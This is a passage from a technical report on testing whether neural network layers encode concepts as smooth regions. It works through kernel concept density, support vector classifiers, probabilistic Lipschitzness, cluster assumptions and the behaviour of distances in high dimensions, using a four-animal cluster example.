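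The space also differs, because a photograph's pixels are fixed, while training determines where its activation lies at each layer of a network. Smoothness might therefore fail for the pixels and at the third layer but hold at the tenth.

Still, smoothness lets a learner find a concept from a few labels, and that makes it a sensible criterion for encoding. In the four-cluster example, someone with a thousand unlabelled activations could label one photograph of each animal and extend those four labels to the rest. Similarly, Voita and Titov's online code is short because the probe learns the concept from few examples.

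### The definition

Crabbé and van der Schaar count a concept $c$ as encoded in a latent space if the space is smooth with respect to the concept. This requires a division of the space into two parts that don't overlap and together cover all of it:

$$\mathcal{H}=\mathcal{H}^c\sqcup\mathcal{H}^{\neg c}$$

The part $\mathcal{H}^c$ is the *concept activation region*, or CAR. It doesn't have to be in one piece. The concept must be mostly present inside the region and mostly absent outside it. Let $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ be the numbers of positive examples whose activations fall inside and outside the region, and let $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ be the same counts for negative examples. The requirement is then

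$$P_{\text{in}}\gg N_{\text{in}},\qquad N_{\text{out}}\gg P_{\text{out}}$$

The symbol $\gg$ means "is much greater than", so positive examples must greatly outnumber negative ones inside the region, and the reverse must hold outside it. Unlike linear separability, this definition allows some exceptions.

The last requirement, smoothness, is that two points close together in a dense part of the space are either both in $\mathcal{H}^c$ or both in $\mathcal{H}^{\neg c}$.

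A region can meet the requirement on counts without meeting the one on close points, or the reverse. Suppose someone labels the photographs in every cluster by coin toss, then draws a tiny bubble around each positive example and takes the union of the bubbles as $\mathcal{H}^c$. The counts would be perfect, but the bubbles would separate close neighbours in dense areas. Conversely, dividing the four clusters into cats and other animals never separates close neighbours, but it puts equal numbers of striped and unstriped animals on each side, so neither side can serve as a region for stripes.

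The concept "taken at dusk" might fail the smoothness test. If every cluster mixes photographs taken at dusk with photographs taken at noon, any division that gets the counts right has to cut through the clusters. The activations might still carry full information about the time of day, if no two photographs have the same activation. Smoothness is therefore a more demanding standard than mutual information. But it is lenient for concepts that never vary within a cluster. Every way of sorting the four animals into two groups passes, including groupings that nobody would think of as a concept.

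Crabbé and van der Schaar treat linear separability as the special case in which the boundary is a hyperplane, although the hyperplane would also have to avoid dense areas. Their definition doesn't give exact thresholds for "close", "dense" and "much greater", so anyone using it has to choose them.

Other researchers have used the name "concept activation region" for something weaker. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), it means the area that a concept's activations occupy in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The paper compares prompts that differ only in a word such as "horse", "pony" or "truck", and reports that the activations for each word form a local cluster.

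### Kernels and concept density

To make "close" numerical, Crabbé and van der Schaar use a *kernel*, a function $\kappa$ that takes two activations and returns a larger number the closer they are. They usually use the Gaussian kernel:

$$\kappa(h,h')=e^{-\gamma^2\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}$$

The bars $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Two identical activations score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, the score is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.018 at a distance of 2. With $\gamma=0.1$, it is still 0.96 at a distance of 2, so the kernel barely distinguishes points that far apart from identical ones.

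The *concept density* at a point $h$ is its average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones:

$$\rho^c(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa\big(h,h^{c}_n\big)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa\big(h,h^{\neg c}_n\big)$$

Here $h^c_n$ is the activation of the $n$th positive example, $h^{\neg c}_n$ is that of the $n$th negative example, and there are $N$ of each. $\rho$ is positive where positive examples are denser and, unlike an ordinary density, negative where negative examples are denser. A value near zero can mean either that the two densities are about equal or that there are no examples nearby.

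The obvious choice for the region $\mathcal{H}^c$ is the set of points where $\rho$ is positive. Statisticians call this rule a Parzen window classifier. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) explains when it is a good rule. With suitable scaling, each of the two averages estimates a probability density. If the concept is present in half of all cases, the sign of $\rho$ then shows whether a new activation is more likely to be positive or negative under those estimates.

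The sign discards some information. The rule assigns a point to one side or the other even if the point is far from every example and has a density of one part in a billion.

### Stripes in the four clusters

We can simplify the calculation by treating each cluster as a point. Neighbouring corners of the square are 2 apart, so their closeness is $a=e^{-4\gamma^2}$. Opposite corners have a squared distance of 8, so their closeness is $e^{-8\gamma^2}$, or $a^2$.

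Now take a tiger, at (1, 1). Half the positive examples are other tigers, with a closeness of 1, and half are zebras at the opposite corner, with a closeness of $a^2$. The negative examples are lions and cows, all at neighbouring corners with a closeness of $a$. So

$$\rho=\frac{1+a^2}{2}-a=\frac{(1-a)^2}{2}$$

By symmetry, zebras have the same value, and lions and cows have its negative. The centre of the square is equally far from all four clusters, so the density there is zero.

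| $\gamma$ | $a$ | Density at tigers and zebras | Density at lions and cows | Density at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.0008 | −0.0008 | 0 |

We can also work out the whole region. For a Gaussian kernel, the density at any point $(h_1,h_2)$ splits into a product:

$$\rho(h)=\tfrac12\,A(h_1)\,A(h_2),\qquad A(t)=e^{-\gamma^2(t-1)^2}-e^{-\gamma^2(t+1)^2}$$

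The function $A(t)$ is positive when $t$ is closer to 1 than to −1, which means when $t$ is positive. The density is therefore positive exactly where $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the same sign. The concept activation region is two separate quarters of the plane, the upper right with the tigers and the lower left with the zebras.

This division puts all the striped animals inside the region and all the others outside. The boundary is the two axes, each 1 unit from the centre of every cluster, so it runs through empty space as long as the clusters are tight. By the definition, this layer therefore encodes stripes as a smooth region, even though the striped and unstriped animals have the same average activation and no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

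### Choosing the width of the kernel

In this tidy example the region is the same for every $\gamma$, but a density of 0.0008 can easily turn negative. Suppose that 60% of the positive examples are tigers and 40% are zebras. With $\gamma=1$, the density at the zebras falls from 0.48 to 0.38, which doesn't change the classification. With $\gamma=0.1$, it falls from 0.0008 to −0.007, and the rule puts every zebra outside the region for stripes.

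This happens because a very wide kernel does little more than compare class means. When $\gamma^2$ times the squared distance is small, the Gaussian kernel is approximately $1-\gamma^2\lVert h-h'\rVert^2$. Substituting this into the definition of concept density gives

$$\rho(h)\approx 2\gamma^2\,h\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)+\text{constant}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. With equal numbers of tigers and zebras, the two means coincide, and only a much smaller term is left to detect stripes. With 60% tigers, $\mu_1$ moves to (0.2, 0.2), and the difference in means swamps that term.

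A very narrow kernel has the opposite problem. Each example dominates its own surroundings, so the sign of $\rho$ reproduces whatever labels the examples have, even if they were assigned at random. This is the division into tiny bubbles again, and perfect accuracy on the training data can't rule it out. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore recommend trying several kernels and comparing their accuracy on held-out examples. In their test on a network that classifies handwritten digits, a Matérn kernel classified the training examples perfectly, but the Gaussian kernel was more accurate on the held-out ones.

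### Why kernels can detect what class means miss

A kernel is also a way of using a linear method in a different space. As Hofmann and colleagues explain, a standard kernel equals the dot product of two transformed activations:

$$\kappa(h,h')=\Phi(h)\cdot\Phi(h')$$

The function $\Phi$ maps each activation into a *feature space*, which usually has many more dimensions. The kernel gives dot products in that space directly, so we don't need to calculate $\Phi$. This shortcut is called the *kernel trick*.

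Substituting this into the definition of concept density gives

$$\rho(h)=\Phi(h)\cdot(m_1-m_0)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $\Phi$ over the positive and negative examples. So $\rho$ is a linear function of the transformed activation, and its weights are the difference between the class means in feature space. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes the Parzen window classifier in these terms, as a comparison of a point's distances to the two class means. That comparison is the same as taking the sign of $\rho$ when both means are equally far from the origin, as they are for stripes in the four clusters. Otherwise it adds a constant.

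The kernel $(h\cdot h')^2$ makes this concrete, because its feature space is small enough to write out. In two dimensions, it corresponds to

$$\Phi(h)=(h_1^2,\;h_1h_2,\;h_2h_1,\;h_2^2)$$

This maps tigers and zebras to (1, 1, 1, 1), and lions and cows to (1, −1, −1, 1). The class means coincided in the original plane but differ here, and the density $\rho(h)=4h_1h_2$ equals 4 for every striped animal and −4 for every unstriped one. However, this kernel isn't a good measure of closeness, because it gives a tiger and a zebra the same score as two tigers.

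The Gaussian kernel does measure closeness, and its feature space has infinitely many dimensions. It is also *characteristic*, which means that two groups have the same mean in feature space only if their distributions are identical (*The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026). Statisticians therefore test whether two samples come from the same distribution by measuring the length of $m_1-m_0$, which they call the maximum mean discrepancy. In the four clusters it is $1-a$, which is 0.98 for $\gamma=1$ and 0.04 for $\gamma=0.1$. They also plot a *witness function*, which has the same form as concept density. According to *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017), it shows where the two distributions differ, while the discrepancy is a single number for the whole space.

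A density $\rho$ that isn't zero everywhere is weak evidence of encoding. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, $\rho$ is zero everywhere only if positive and negative examples have exactly the same distribution, which is also the only case in which the activations carry no mutual information about the concept. The region definition is stricter than requiring nonzero mutual information because the concept's examples must fall mostly on the correct side of a boundary that avoids dense areas.

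### The support vector classifier

Calculating $\rho$ at one point requires comparing it with every positive and negative example, so the cost grows with the size of the concept sets. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore use a *support vector classifier* to define the region in practice. It places an activation inside the region if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_n\,\kappa\big(h,h^{c}_n\big)-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha'_n\,\kappa\big(h,h^{\neg c}_n\big)+\beta>0$$

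This resembles the concept density, but each example now has its own weight, $\alpha_n$ or $\alpha'_n$, and a constant $\beta$ is added. Fitting the classifier means finding weights that maximize the gap in feature space between the boundary and the nearest examples. Most practical versions also allow some examples inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary, at a penalty.

Examples that are well on the correct side get a weight of zero and drop out of the sums. The remaining examples are the *support vectors*. If each of the four clusters consisted of 100 photographs at exactly the same point, calculating $\rho$ would take 400 comparisons, while a support vector classifier could use just four, one for each animal.

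Hofmann and colleagues describe a version of the classifier with a setting $\nu$ between 0 and 1. If the fitted classifier has a positive margin, at least a fraction $\nu$ of the examples are support vectors. At $\nu=1$, every example has the same weight, and the result is the Parzen window classifier with a different scale and a shifted threshold. For smaller values, the boundary can move, so the support vector classifier can classify some inputs differently from the sign of $\rho$, rather than just calculating that sign faster.

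In the case with 60% tigers and $\gamma=0.1$, the sign of $\rho$ put all the zebras on the wrong side because there were fewer of them. A support vector classifier that allows no training errors would still place them correctly, because its solution depends on where the examples are and not on how many share a position. With such a wide kernel, it would need to give each cluster a total weight of about 650, compared with about 1 when $\gamma=1$. A classifier with a low penalty for errors may not use weights that large.

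### Local concept vectors

A region with a curved or broken boundary has no single vector perpendicular to it, so it doesn't provide a concept activation vector in the usual sense. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest using the gradient of the concept density, $\nabla\rho(h)$, instead. This is the vector that points in the direction in which $\rho$ rises fastest from $h$, and its length is the rate of increase. It acts as a *local concept vector*, because it can be different at every point. For the Gaussian kernel, it is

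$$\nabla\rho(h)=\frac{2\gamma^2}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\kappa\big(h,h^c_n\big)\big(h^c_n-h\big)-\kappa\big(h,h^{\neg c}_n\big)\big(h^{\neg c}_n-h\big)\Big]$$

Each positive example contributes an arrow pointing from $h$ towards the example, and each negative example contributes an arrow pointing from $h$ directly away from the example. Examples nearer to $h$ contribute longer arrows, except at very short distances.

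In the four clusters with $\gamma=1$, the local vectors halfway along the sides of the square are:

| Point | Between | Local concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | lions and tigers | (0, 0.72) |
| (−1, 0) | cows and zebras | (0, −0.72) |
| (0, 1) | cows and tigers | (0.72, 0) |
| (0, −1) | lions and zebras | (−0.72, 0) |

Every vector points from the unstriped animal to the striped one. The first two match the steps from the previous section, where adding stripes moved a lion up and a cow down. The four vectors add up to zero, so no single vector could replace them.

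Local vectors are less informative where the photographs are. At the centre of the lion cluster, the vector is only about (−0.04, 0.04), some 14 times shorter than those in the table. It points diagonally towards the centre of the square rather than towards the tigers or the zebras, because both are equally far from the lions and contribute equally to the vector.

Kim and colleagues use concept activation vectors to measure how sensitive a network's output is to a concept, and local vectors extend this to curved regions. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $c$ for an input $x$ becomes

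$$S^c_k(x)=\nabla\rho^c(h)\cdot\nabla l_k(h),\qquad h=g(x)$$

Here $l_k(h)$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The result is positive if a small move towards more of the concept would make the class more probable.

Suppose we use class scores instead of probabilities, with a tiger score of $h_1+h_2$ and a zebra score of $-h_1-h_2$, as in the earlier classifier example. Between lions and tigers, moving along the local vector raises the tiger score and lowers the zebra score. Between cows and zebras, it does the reverse. So adding stripes makes a cat look more like a tiger and a cow look more like a zebra. A fixed vector can't reproduce this, because moving along it changes the tiger score by the same amount everywhere.

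Crabbé and van der Schaar also use the gradient of $\rho$ to find which parts of an input, such as pixels, matter for a concept. The support vector classifier can't be used for this because its output jumps between 0 and 1 at the boundary. They first tried a density that included only the support vectors, but the importance scores often vanished, probably because a Gaussian kernel is close to zero for any activation that isn't near a support vector. They went back to the full density, with at most 250 examples in each set, and tuned $\gamma$ until the sign of $\rho$ separated the positive and negative examples.

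With a linear kernel, $\kappa(h,h')=h\cdot h'$, the density simplifies to

$$\rho(h)=h\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0),\qquad\nabla\rho(h)=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

With a linear kernel, the gradient no longer depends on $h$, so the local vectors are all the same: each is the difference between the class means. For "cat", this is (2, 0) at every point, the same direction as one of the concept activation vectors that separate cats from the other animals. A support vector classifier with the same kernel may give a different direction, because it maximizes the margin between the classes instead of comparing their means. For stripes, the class means coincide, so with this kernel the density and its gradient are zero everywhere.

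## What conditions does the smoothness definition need, and can it be made exact?

The region definition that Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed contains several words with no fixed size. Before applying it to real activations, a researcher has to settle these matters:

- How close is "close"? If the researcher checks only the examples, any set of distinct activations passes once the threshold is below the smallest distance between a positive and a negative example. That includes examples labelled by coin toss.
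- How dense is "high-density", and in which points? The concept's examples can be crowded in places where the network's everyday inputs are rare.
- How lopsided is "mostly"? A region with 99 positive examples and 1 negative one surely qualifies, and one with 55 and 45 surely doesn't, but the definition sets no line between them.
- Which distance? Straight-line distance gives every coordinate equal weight, so multiplying one coordinate by ten can change which points are neighbours.

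The concept density $\rho$ doesn't define what "high-density" means, because it is near zero both in empty space and in a crowded area with an even mix. The region's boundary is where $\rho$ is zero, so we can't use $\rho$ to tell whether the boundary is crowded.

We could measure crowding by adding the average closeness to positive examples and to negative examples, instead of subtracting one from the other, but the result would depend on the kernel's width. In the four clusters of animals with $\gamma=1$, the sum halfway between lions and tigers is 72% of its value at the tigers, although there are no photographs there. With a narrower kernel, $\gamma=2$, it is under 4%. The drop is steep because doubling $\gamma$ quadruples the exponent in the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\gamma^2\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}$.

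### A hyperplane is not enough

Crabbé and van der Schaar remark that linear separability is "trivially included" in their definition. That is true only if there is a gap between the classes. (The counterexample below and the arguments in the next three subsections are this report's own, except where they name a source.)

Suppose the activations are single numbers spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the concept is "$h>0$". A threshold at 0 separates the examples perfectly. But −0.001 and 0.001 fall on opposite sides of it, even though they are very close together and the activations there are as dense as anywhere else.

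No other division works either. Whatever distance counts as close, a chain of points can run from −1 to 1 with each point closer than that to the next. Smoothness requires neighboring points in the chain to be on the same side, so the whole interval is on one side, and that side contains as many negative examples as positive ones.

A layer can easily fail to encode a graded concept as a smooth region, even if a linear probe reads the concept perfectly. For example, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in GPT-2's activations. The concept "after 1950" splits this curve at a point where consecutive years are about as close together as they are on either side.

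This verdict may be reasonable, since nothing in the arrangement of the years makes 1950 special. But it means the region definition isn't just a looser version of linear separability, because "$h>0$" has a separating threshold and no smooth region. The reverse is also possible, since stripes in the four clusters have a smooth region but no separating line. Separability implies smoothness only if the hyperplane runs through a gap wider than the distance that counts as close, or at least through an area too sparse to matter.

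### Accuracy doesn't show where the boundary runs

In practice, researchers fit a kernel classifier and check its accuracy on held-out examples. With 500 training examples from the evenly spread interval, a support vector classifier with a linear kernel puts its threshold midway between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. On average, this misclassifies about one new example in 1,000, so the concept passes the usual test even though it fails the definition.

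Conversely, a very wide kernel can produce a low score for a layer whose clusters are tight, far apart and unmixed. In the earlier case with 60% tigers, 40% zebras and such a kernel, the sign of $\rho$ put every zebra on the wrong side, so its accuracy on equal numbers of striped and unstriped photographs would be 80%.

The smoothness condition concerns how densely the data lie near the classifier's boundary. Accuracy measures only how often the classifier is wrong, so testing the definition requires a separate measurement of density near the boundary. When Mey and Loog wrote their 2020 survey, they knew of no work that formalized low-density separation directly and proved guarantees for it.

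### Kernels that can fit any labels

The requirement that positive examples predominate inside the region is even easier to satisfy on training data. By a standard theorem, the matrix of Gaussian kernel values between any $N$ distinct activations is invertible. So for any labels and any kernel width, some set of weights makes the classifier output exactly 1 at every positive example and −1 at every negative one.

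With two activations and opposite labels, the weights are easy to find. If the closeness between the activations is $k$, they are

$$\pm\frac{1}{1-k}$$

This is ±10 for $k=0.9$ and ±1,000 for $k=0.999$. Separating near-identical activations is always possible, but it takes very large weights. Penalizing large weights can prevent such fits, and testing on held-out data can detect them. Without either safeguard, perfect counts on the training examples show only that the activations are distinct, which is already almost certain for different prompts to a language model.

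### Every grouping of clusters passes

Suppose that a layer sorts its inputs into $K$ tight clusters with wide gaps between them. Assigning each cluster to one of two sides gives $2^K$ possibilities. Swapping the sides leaves the division unchanged, which halves the number, and one of the remaining divisions puts everything on the same side. That leaves

$$2^{K-1}-1$$

ways to split the clusters, and each of them meets the smoothness definition. For the four animals there are 7 splits, of which a straight line can make 6. For the ten handwritten digits there are 511. They include even against odd, and also 2, 4 and 6 against the rest, which are the digits whose English names contain no letter "e". With 1,000 classes, the number has 301 digits.

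A network that learned only to tell digits apart would therefore "encode" hundreds of properties of digits that played no part in its training. The definition counts them all as encoded because it depends only on the clusters' positions and labels.

Linear separability has the same weakness in a large layer, as Cover's count showed, so the problem isn't a reason to prefer linear probes there. Counting all 511 concepts as encoded is correct in the sense used in semi-supervised learning, since a person with one labelled example from each cluster could extend any of them to all the other examples. But most people who say that a network encodes evenness mean more than that it keeps the ten digits apart.

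### Probabilistic Lipschitzness

Three of these problems arise because the definition is vague about distance and density. One way to make it exact starts from the *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how quickly a function can change:

$$|C(h)-C(h')|\le L\,\lVert h-h'\rVert$$

Here $C(h)$ is the concept's label, 1 or 0, and $L$ is a constant. If two activations have opposite labels, the left side is 1, so they must be at least $1/L$ apart. Urner, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Access to Unlabeled Data can Speed up Prediction Time*, point out that this condition is very strict. On a connected space, only constant yes-or-no functions satisfy it, for the same reason that the walk from −1 to 1 could never change sides.

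They relaxed the condition by allowing some activations to violate it, and more of them at larger distances. Write $r$ for the distance. The concept is *probabilistically Lipschitz* with respect to an increasing function $\phi$ if, for every $r>0$,

$$\Pr_{h}\Big[\text{some } h' \text{ with } C(h')\ne C(h) \text{ has } \lVert h-h'\rVert\le r\Big]\le\phi(r)$$

The left side is the share of activations that have an oppositely labelled point within distance $r$. The smallest $\phi$ that works is a curve showing how quickly conflicts appear as the radius grows. Here are its values for four arrangements of points between −1 and 1:

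| Activations and labels | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, "h > 0" | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Thinning out towards 0 (density \|h\|), "h > 0" | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Empty between −0.2 and 0.2, "h > 0" | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Evenly spread, labels by coin toss | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the curve starts with a stretch of zeros, there is a true gap. The thinning density has no gap, but conflicts are much rarer at small distances than in the even spread. The curve therefore gives a degree of smoothness instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

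This definition doesn't require a single threshold for "close", because it covers every distance. It uses a probability, so it also accounts for density: a boundary in a sparse area affects few activations. The curve doesn't depend on a classifier, so high accuracy or a flexible kernel can't hide a crowded boundary. How low the curve must be for a concept to count as encoded remains open. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, suggests that the curve could measure the quality of a feature representation, which is close to what the region definition needs.

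The smoothness definition is sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose a concept is perfectly smooth, each activation has 100 neighbours within distance $r$, and annotators mislabel 1% of the examples at random. About 64% of activations then have at least one oppositely labelled neighbour. Urner's version of the definition ignores exceptions that have zero probability, but errors scattered through the data still violate it. Urner also discusses a less strict condition, "niceness", based on the average label in each neighbourhood. In the example, most neighbourhoods would still have an average label close to 0 or 1.

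*Functions with average smoothness* replaces a function's worst-case Lipschitz constant with the average of its local slopes, which can be far smaller.

Smoothness of this kind reduces the number of labels a learner needs. Urner, Wulff and Ben-David (2013), in *PLAL*, used it to prove savings for learners that choose which examples to have labelled. But the guarantees get much worse as dimensions are added. Urner's thesis considers a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training example. If the data lie in a cube with sides of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ needs no more than

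$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon\,\delta\,e}\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\phi^{-1}(\varepsilon/2)}\right)^{d}$$

labelled examples. Here $e\approx2.718$, and $\phi^{-1}(\varepsilon/2)$ is the smallest distance at which the curve reaches $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose that the gap between the classes is 0.5 and that $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1. The formula gives about 590 examples in two dimensions and 7.5 billion in ten.

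Easy cases need far fewer labels. For the four clusters, one labelled photograph of each animal is enough. But Urner also proved that, for some distributions, the number of labels every learner needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

If the labels are correct, estimating the curve from a sample tends to make the concept look smoother than it is. The sample may miss the oppositely labelled points closest to an activation, so it can overstate the distance to the nearest one but can't understate it.

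### Cluster assumptions with explicit thresholds

Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, instead makes "dense" exact. Let $p(h)$ be the probability density of the activations and choose a threshold $\lambda>0$. The *level set* contains every point at least that dense:

$$\Gamma(\lambda)=\{h: p(h)\ge\lambda\}$$

The level set may consist of several connected pieces $T_1, T_2,\dots$, which are the clusters. The assumption is that the more likely label is the same throughout each cluster. Two points then count as close if a path through dense areas connects them, however far apart they are.

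The assumption restricts labels only inside the level set, so lowering $\lambda$ makes it more demanding because the set covers more points. For the evenly spread interval, where the density is 0.5 everywhere, any $\lambda$ up to 0.5 gives a single piece with both labels, so the assumption fails. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the level set is empty and the assumption holds trivially.

Rigollet lets the user choose $\lambda$ but suggests setting it by fixing the probability that a point falls outside the level set. If a researcher requires the level set to contain 99% of activations, the even spread fails, as it should. The spread that thins out towards 0 passes, because $\lambda=0.1$ removes only the middle 1% of activations and leaves two pieces with one label each.

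"The more likely label" is a weak version of "mostly", since 51% is enough. Rigollet measures how clear-cut a cluster is by

$$\delta_j=\int_{T_j}|2P(C=1\mid h)-1|\,p(h)\,dh$$

This equals the cluster's share of all activations if the activation determines the label, and 0 if every label in the cluster is a coin toss. For someone who already knows the clusters and labels each by majority vote, the expected error on the level set exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

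$$2\sum_j\delta_j\,e^{-n\delta_j^2/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled examples. With four equal, unmixed clusters, each $\delta_j$ is 1/4, and 200 labels bring the bound down to 0.4%. The dimension doesn't appear in this formula at all.

The number of unlabelled points needed to find the clusters grows quickly with the dimension $d$. Rigollet estimates the clusters from $m$ unlabelled points, assuming that the clusters have no extremely thin parts and are some minimum distance apart. For one moderate setting of the theorem's smoothness conditions, the error from this step falls roughly as $m^{-1/(d+2)}$. Cutting that error to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many points in two dimensions and a trillion times as many in ten.

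*Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) allows clusters to overlap. As Mey and Loog explain, the paper models the density as a mixture of components, each with its own region and its own smoothly varying label probabilities. Overlapping regions divide the space into *decision sets*. For two clusters, these are the region they share and the regions that belong to only one of them. Label probabilities can jump at the edge of a decision set but vary smoothly inside it.

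The margin $\eta$ is the smallest separation between clusters, or the smallest width of a decision set with a minus sign if they overlap. (Singh and colleagues write $\gamma$, the symbol used here for the kernel's width.) In their *Errata for NIPS 2008 paper "Unlabeled data"*, they corrected the definition of the margin by replacing a maximum with a minimum, as a smallest width requires. A learner can find the decision sets from $m$ unlabelled points if

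$$|\eta|>6\sqrt d\,\kappa_0\left(\frac{(\ln m)^2}{m}\right)^{1/d}$$

where $\kappa_0$ is a constant. With a million points, the last factor is 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.42 in ten and 0.92 in a hundred. Halving the narrowest gap that the theorem covers takes more than $2^d$ times as many points, or over a thousand times as many in ten dimensions.

*Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (2019) restates a simpler version, in which any two clusters are at least $\eta$ apart. A footnote adds that inputs with the same label need not form a single cluster, so stripes in the four-cluster example would qualify.

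### Disagreement between neighbours

Finding each activation's nearest neighbours is easy even in thousands of dimensions, where estimating a density requires strong assumptions. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022) estimates how smooth labels are on a pretrained model's embeddings by taking the average share of nearby points that have a different label. Nearby points can be either those within a fixed radius or the nearest neighbours.

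The same idea has a standard form in *graph signal processing*, the study of values attached to the points of a network of links. Gripon, Lassance and others in that field have applied it to the layers of neural networks. Link each activation to its $k$ nearest neighbours, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if activations $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. If $s_i$ is the label of activation $i$, the *label variation* as a share of all links is

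$$V=\frac{\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(s_i-s_j)^2}{\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}}$$

The squared difference is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, so $V$ is the fraction of links that join opposite labels. The numerator is often written $s^\top Ls$, where $L$, the graph's *Laplacian*, is the diagonal matrix of each point's number of links, minus $A$. Some versions give closer neighbours more weight.

$V$ is 0 for the four clusters, as long as each has more than $k$ photographs. If the labels are shuffled, $V$ is about $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive examples. That is 50% if half the examples are positive and 18% if one in ten is, so a $V$ of 15% would be good in the first case and poor in the second. Mislabelling 1% of examples in well-separated clusters raises $V$ only to about 2%, so $V$ is much less sensitive to errors than probabilistic Lipschitzness.

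However, $V$ can be low even when there is no gap at the boundary. If 1,000 points are evenly spaced between −1 and 1 and each is linked to its ten nearest neighbours, a boundary at 0 cuts 15 of about 5,000 links, so $V$ is 0.3%. With 100,000 points it would be 0.003%. To see that there is no gap, a researcher has to compare the boundary with others nearby. A boundary at 0.3 also cuts 15 links, whereas if the points had a gap at 0, the boundary there would cut fewer links than the others.

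The table compares the exact versions, using the evenly spread interval as a test case:

| Version | "Close" | "Dense" | "Mostly" | Result for "h > 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Lipschitzness | Within r, for every r | Weighted by how common activations are | Few activations near an opposite label | Conflicts at every distance |
| Rigollet's assumption | Joined by a dense path | Density of at least λ | Same likelier label throughout a cluster | Fails unless λ excludes every point |
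| Neighbour graph | Among the k nearest | No threshold | Few links between opposite labels | Nearly perfect score |

None of them rules out arbitrary groupings. All 511 two-way splits of ten well-separated digits have no conflicts at distances below the gap, satisfy Rigollet's assumption for a suitable $\lambda$, and cut no links. A better measure of distance or density can't fix this, because the splits differ only in how people label the clusters. To rule out an arbitrary concept, we need controls that compare it with other labellings.

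### Distances in thousands of dimensions

The versions above still need a distance. Mey and Loog describe a proposal by Azizyan and others that makes distance depend on density. The distance between two activations is the smallest value, over all paths $t\mapsto q(t)$ between them at unit speed, of

$$\int e^{-\alpha\,p(q(t))}\,dt$$

where $p$ is a smoothed estimate of the density. With $\alpha=0$, this is ordinary distance. With $\alpha=2$, a path of length 2 through an area where $p=1$ counts as only 0.27, while one of the same length through empty space still counts as 2. Two ends of a crescent can then be closer than two points on either side of a gap. But a researcher has to choose $\alpha$, for example by testing several values on held-out data, and has to estimate the density first.

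Estimating density or finding relevant neighbours becomes difficult in high dimensions because distances *concentrate*: nearly all pairs of points end up about equally far apart. A squared distance is a sum with one term for each coordinate. If the coordinates are independent and similar in scale, the sum grows in proportion to $d$, while its random variation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt d$. For pairs of random points whose coordinates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the distances are:

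| Dimensions | Average distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 23% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.0 | 7% |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 1.0 | 1% |

This can make a meaningless concept look smooth. If we label 1,000 such points in 4,096 dimensions by coin toss and estimate the curve $\phi$ from them, the estimate is zero up to a distance of about 85, because no two points are closer than that, and it jumps to 1 by about 90. The curve resembles that of two classes with a large gap between them, although the labels are random. A researcher can detect the mistake by checking whether activations with the *same* label are closer together than activations with different labels. They are much closer in well-separated clusters, but no closer when the labels come from coin tosses.

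Concentration can also hide a real concept. Suppose two clouds of points like these, one positive and one negative, have centres 5 apart, and each has a standard deviation of 1 along the line between the centres. A threshold halfway along that line classifies 99.4% of points correctly, and the density at the midpoint is less than a tenth of the density at either centre. But the other 4,095 coordinates add so much random distance that pairs from different clouds are, on average, only 0.14 further apart than pairs from the same cloud. With 500 examples of each class, more than a third of the points have a nearest neighbour with the opposite label. A linear probe that uses the difference between the two sample means as its weights would still be about 97% accurate on new points.

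Arora and Risteski (2017), in *Provable benefits of representation learning*, point out that nearest-neighbour methods assume that labels change slowly with distance and that the data are dense enough for a new point's neighbours to be relevant to its label. They show that natural models of data can violate these assumptions. The two clouds violate the density assumption, because 1,000 points are far too few to cover a 4,096-dimensional space densely.

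Real activations are usually less spread out than these clouds, so the number of coordinates can exaggerate the problem. If the coordinates are independent and roughly normal with variances $\sigma_i^2$, the relative spread of squared distances is the same as for

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}$$

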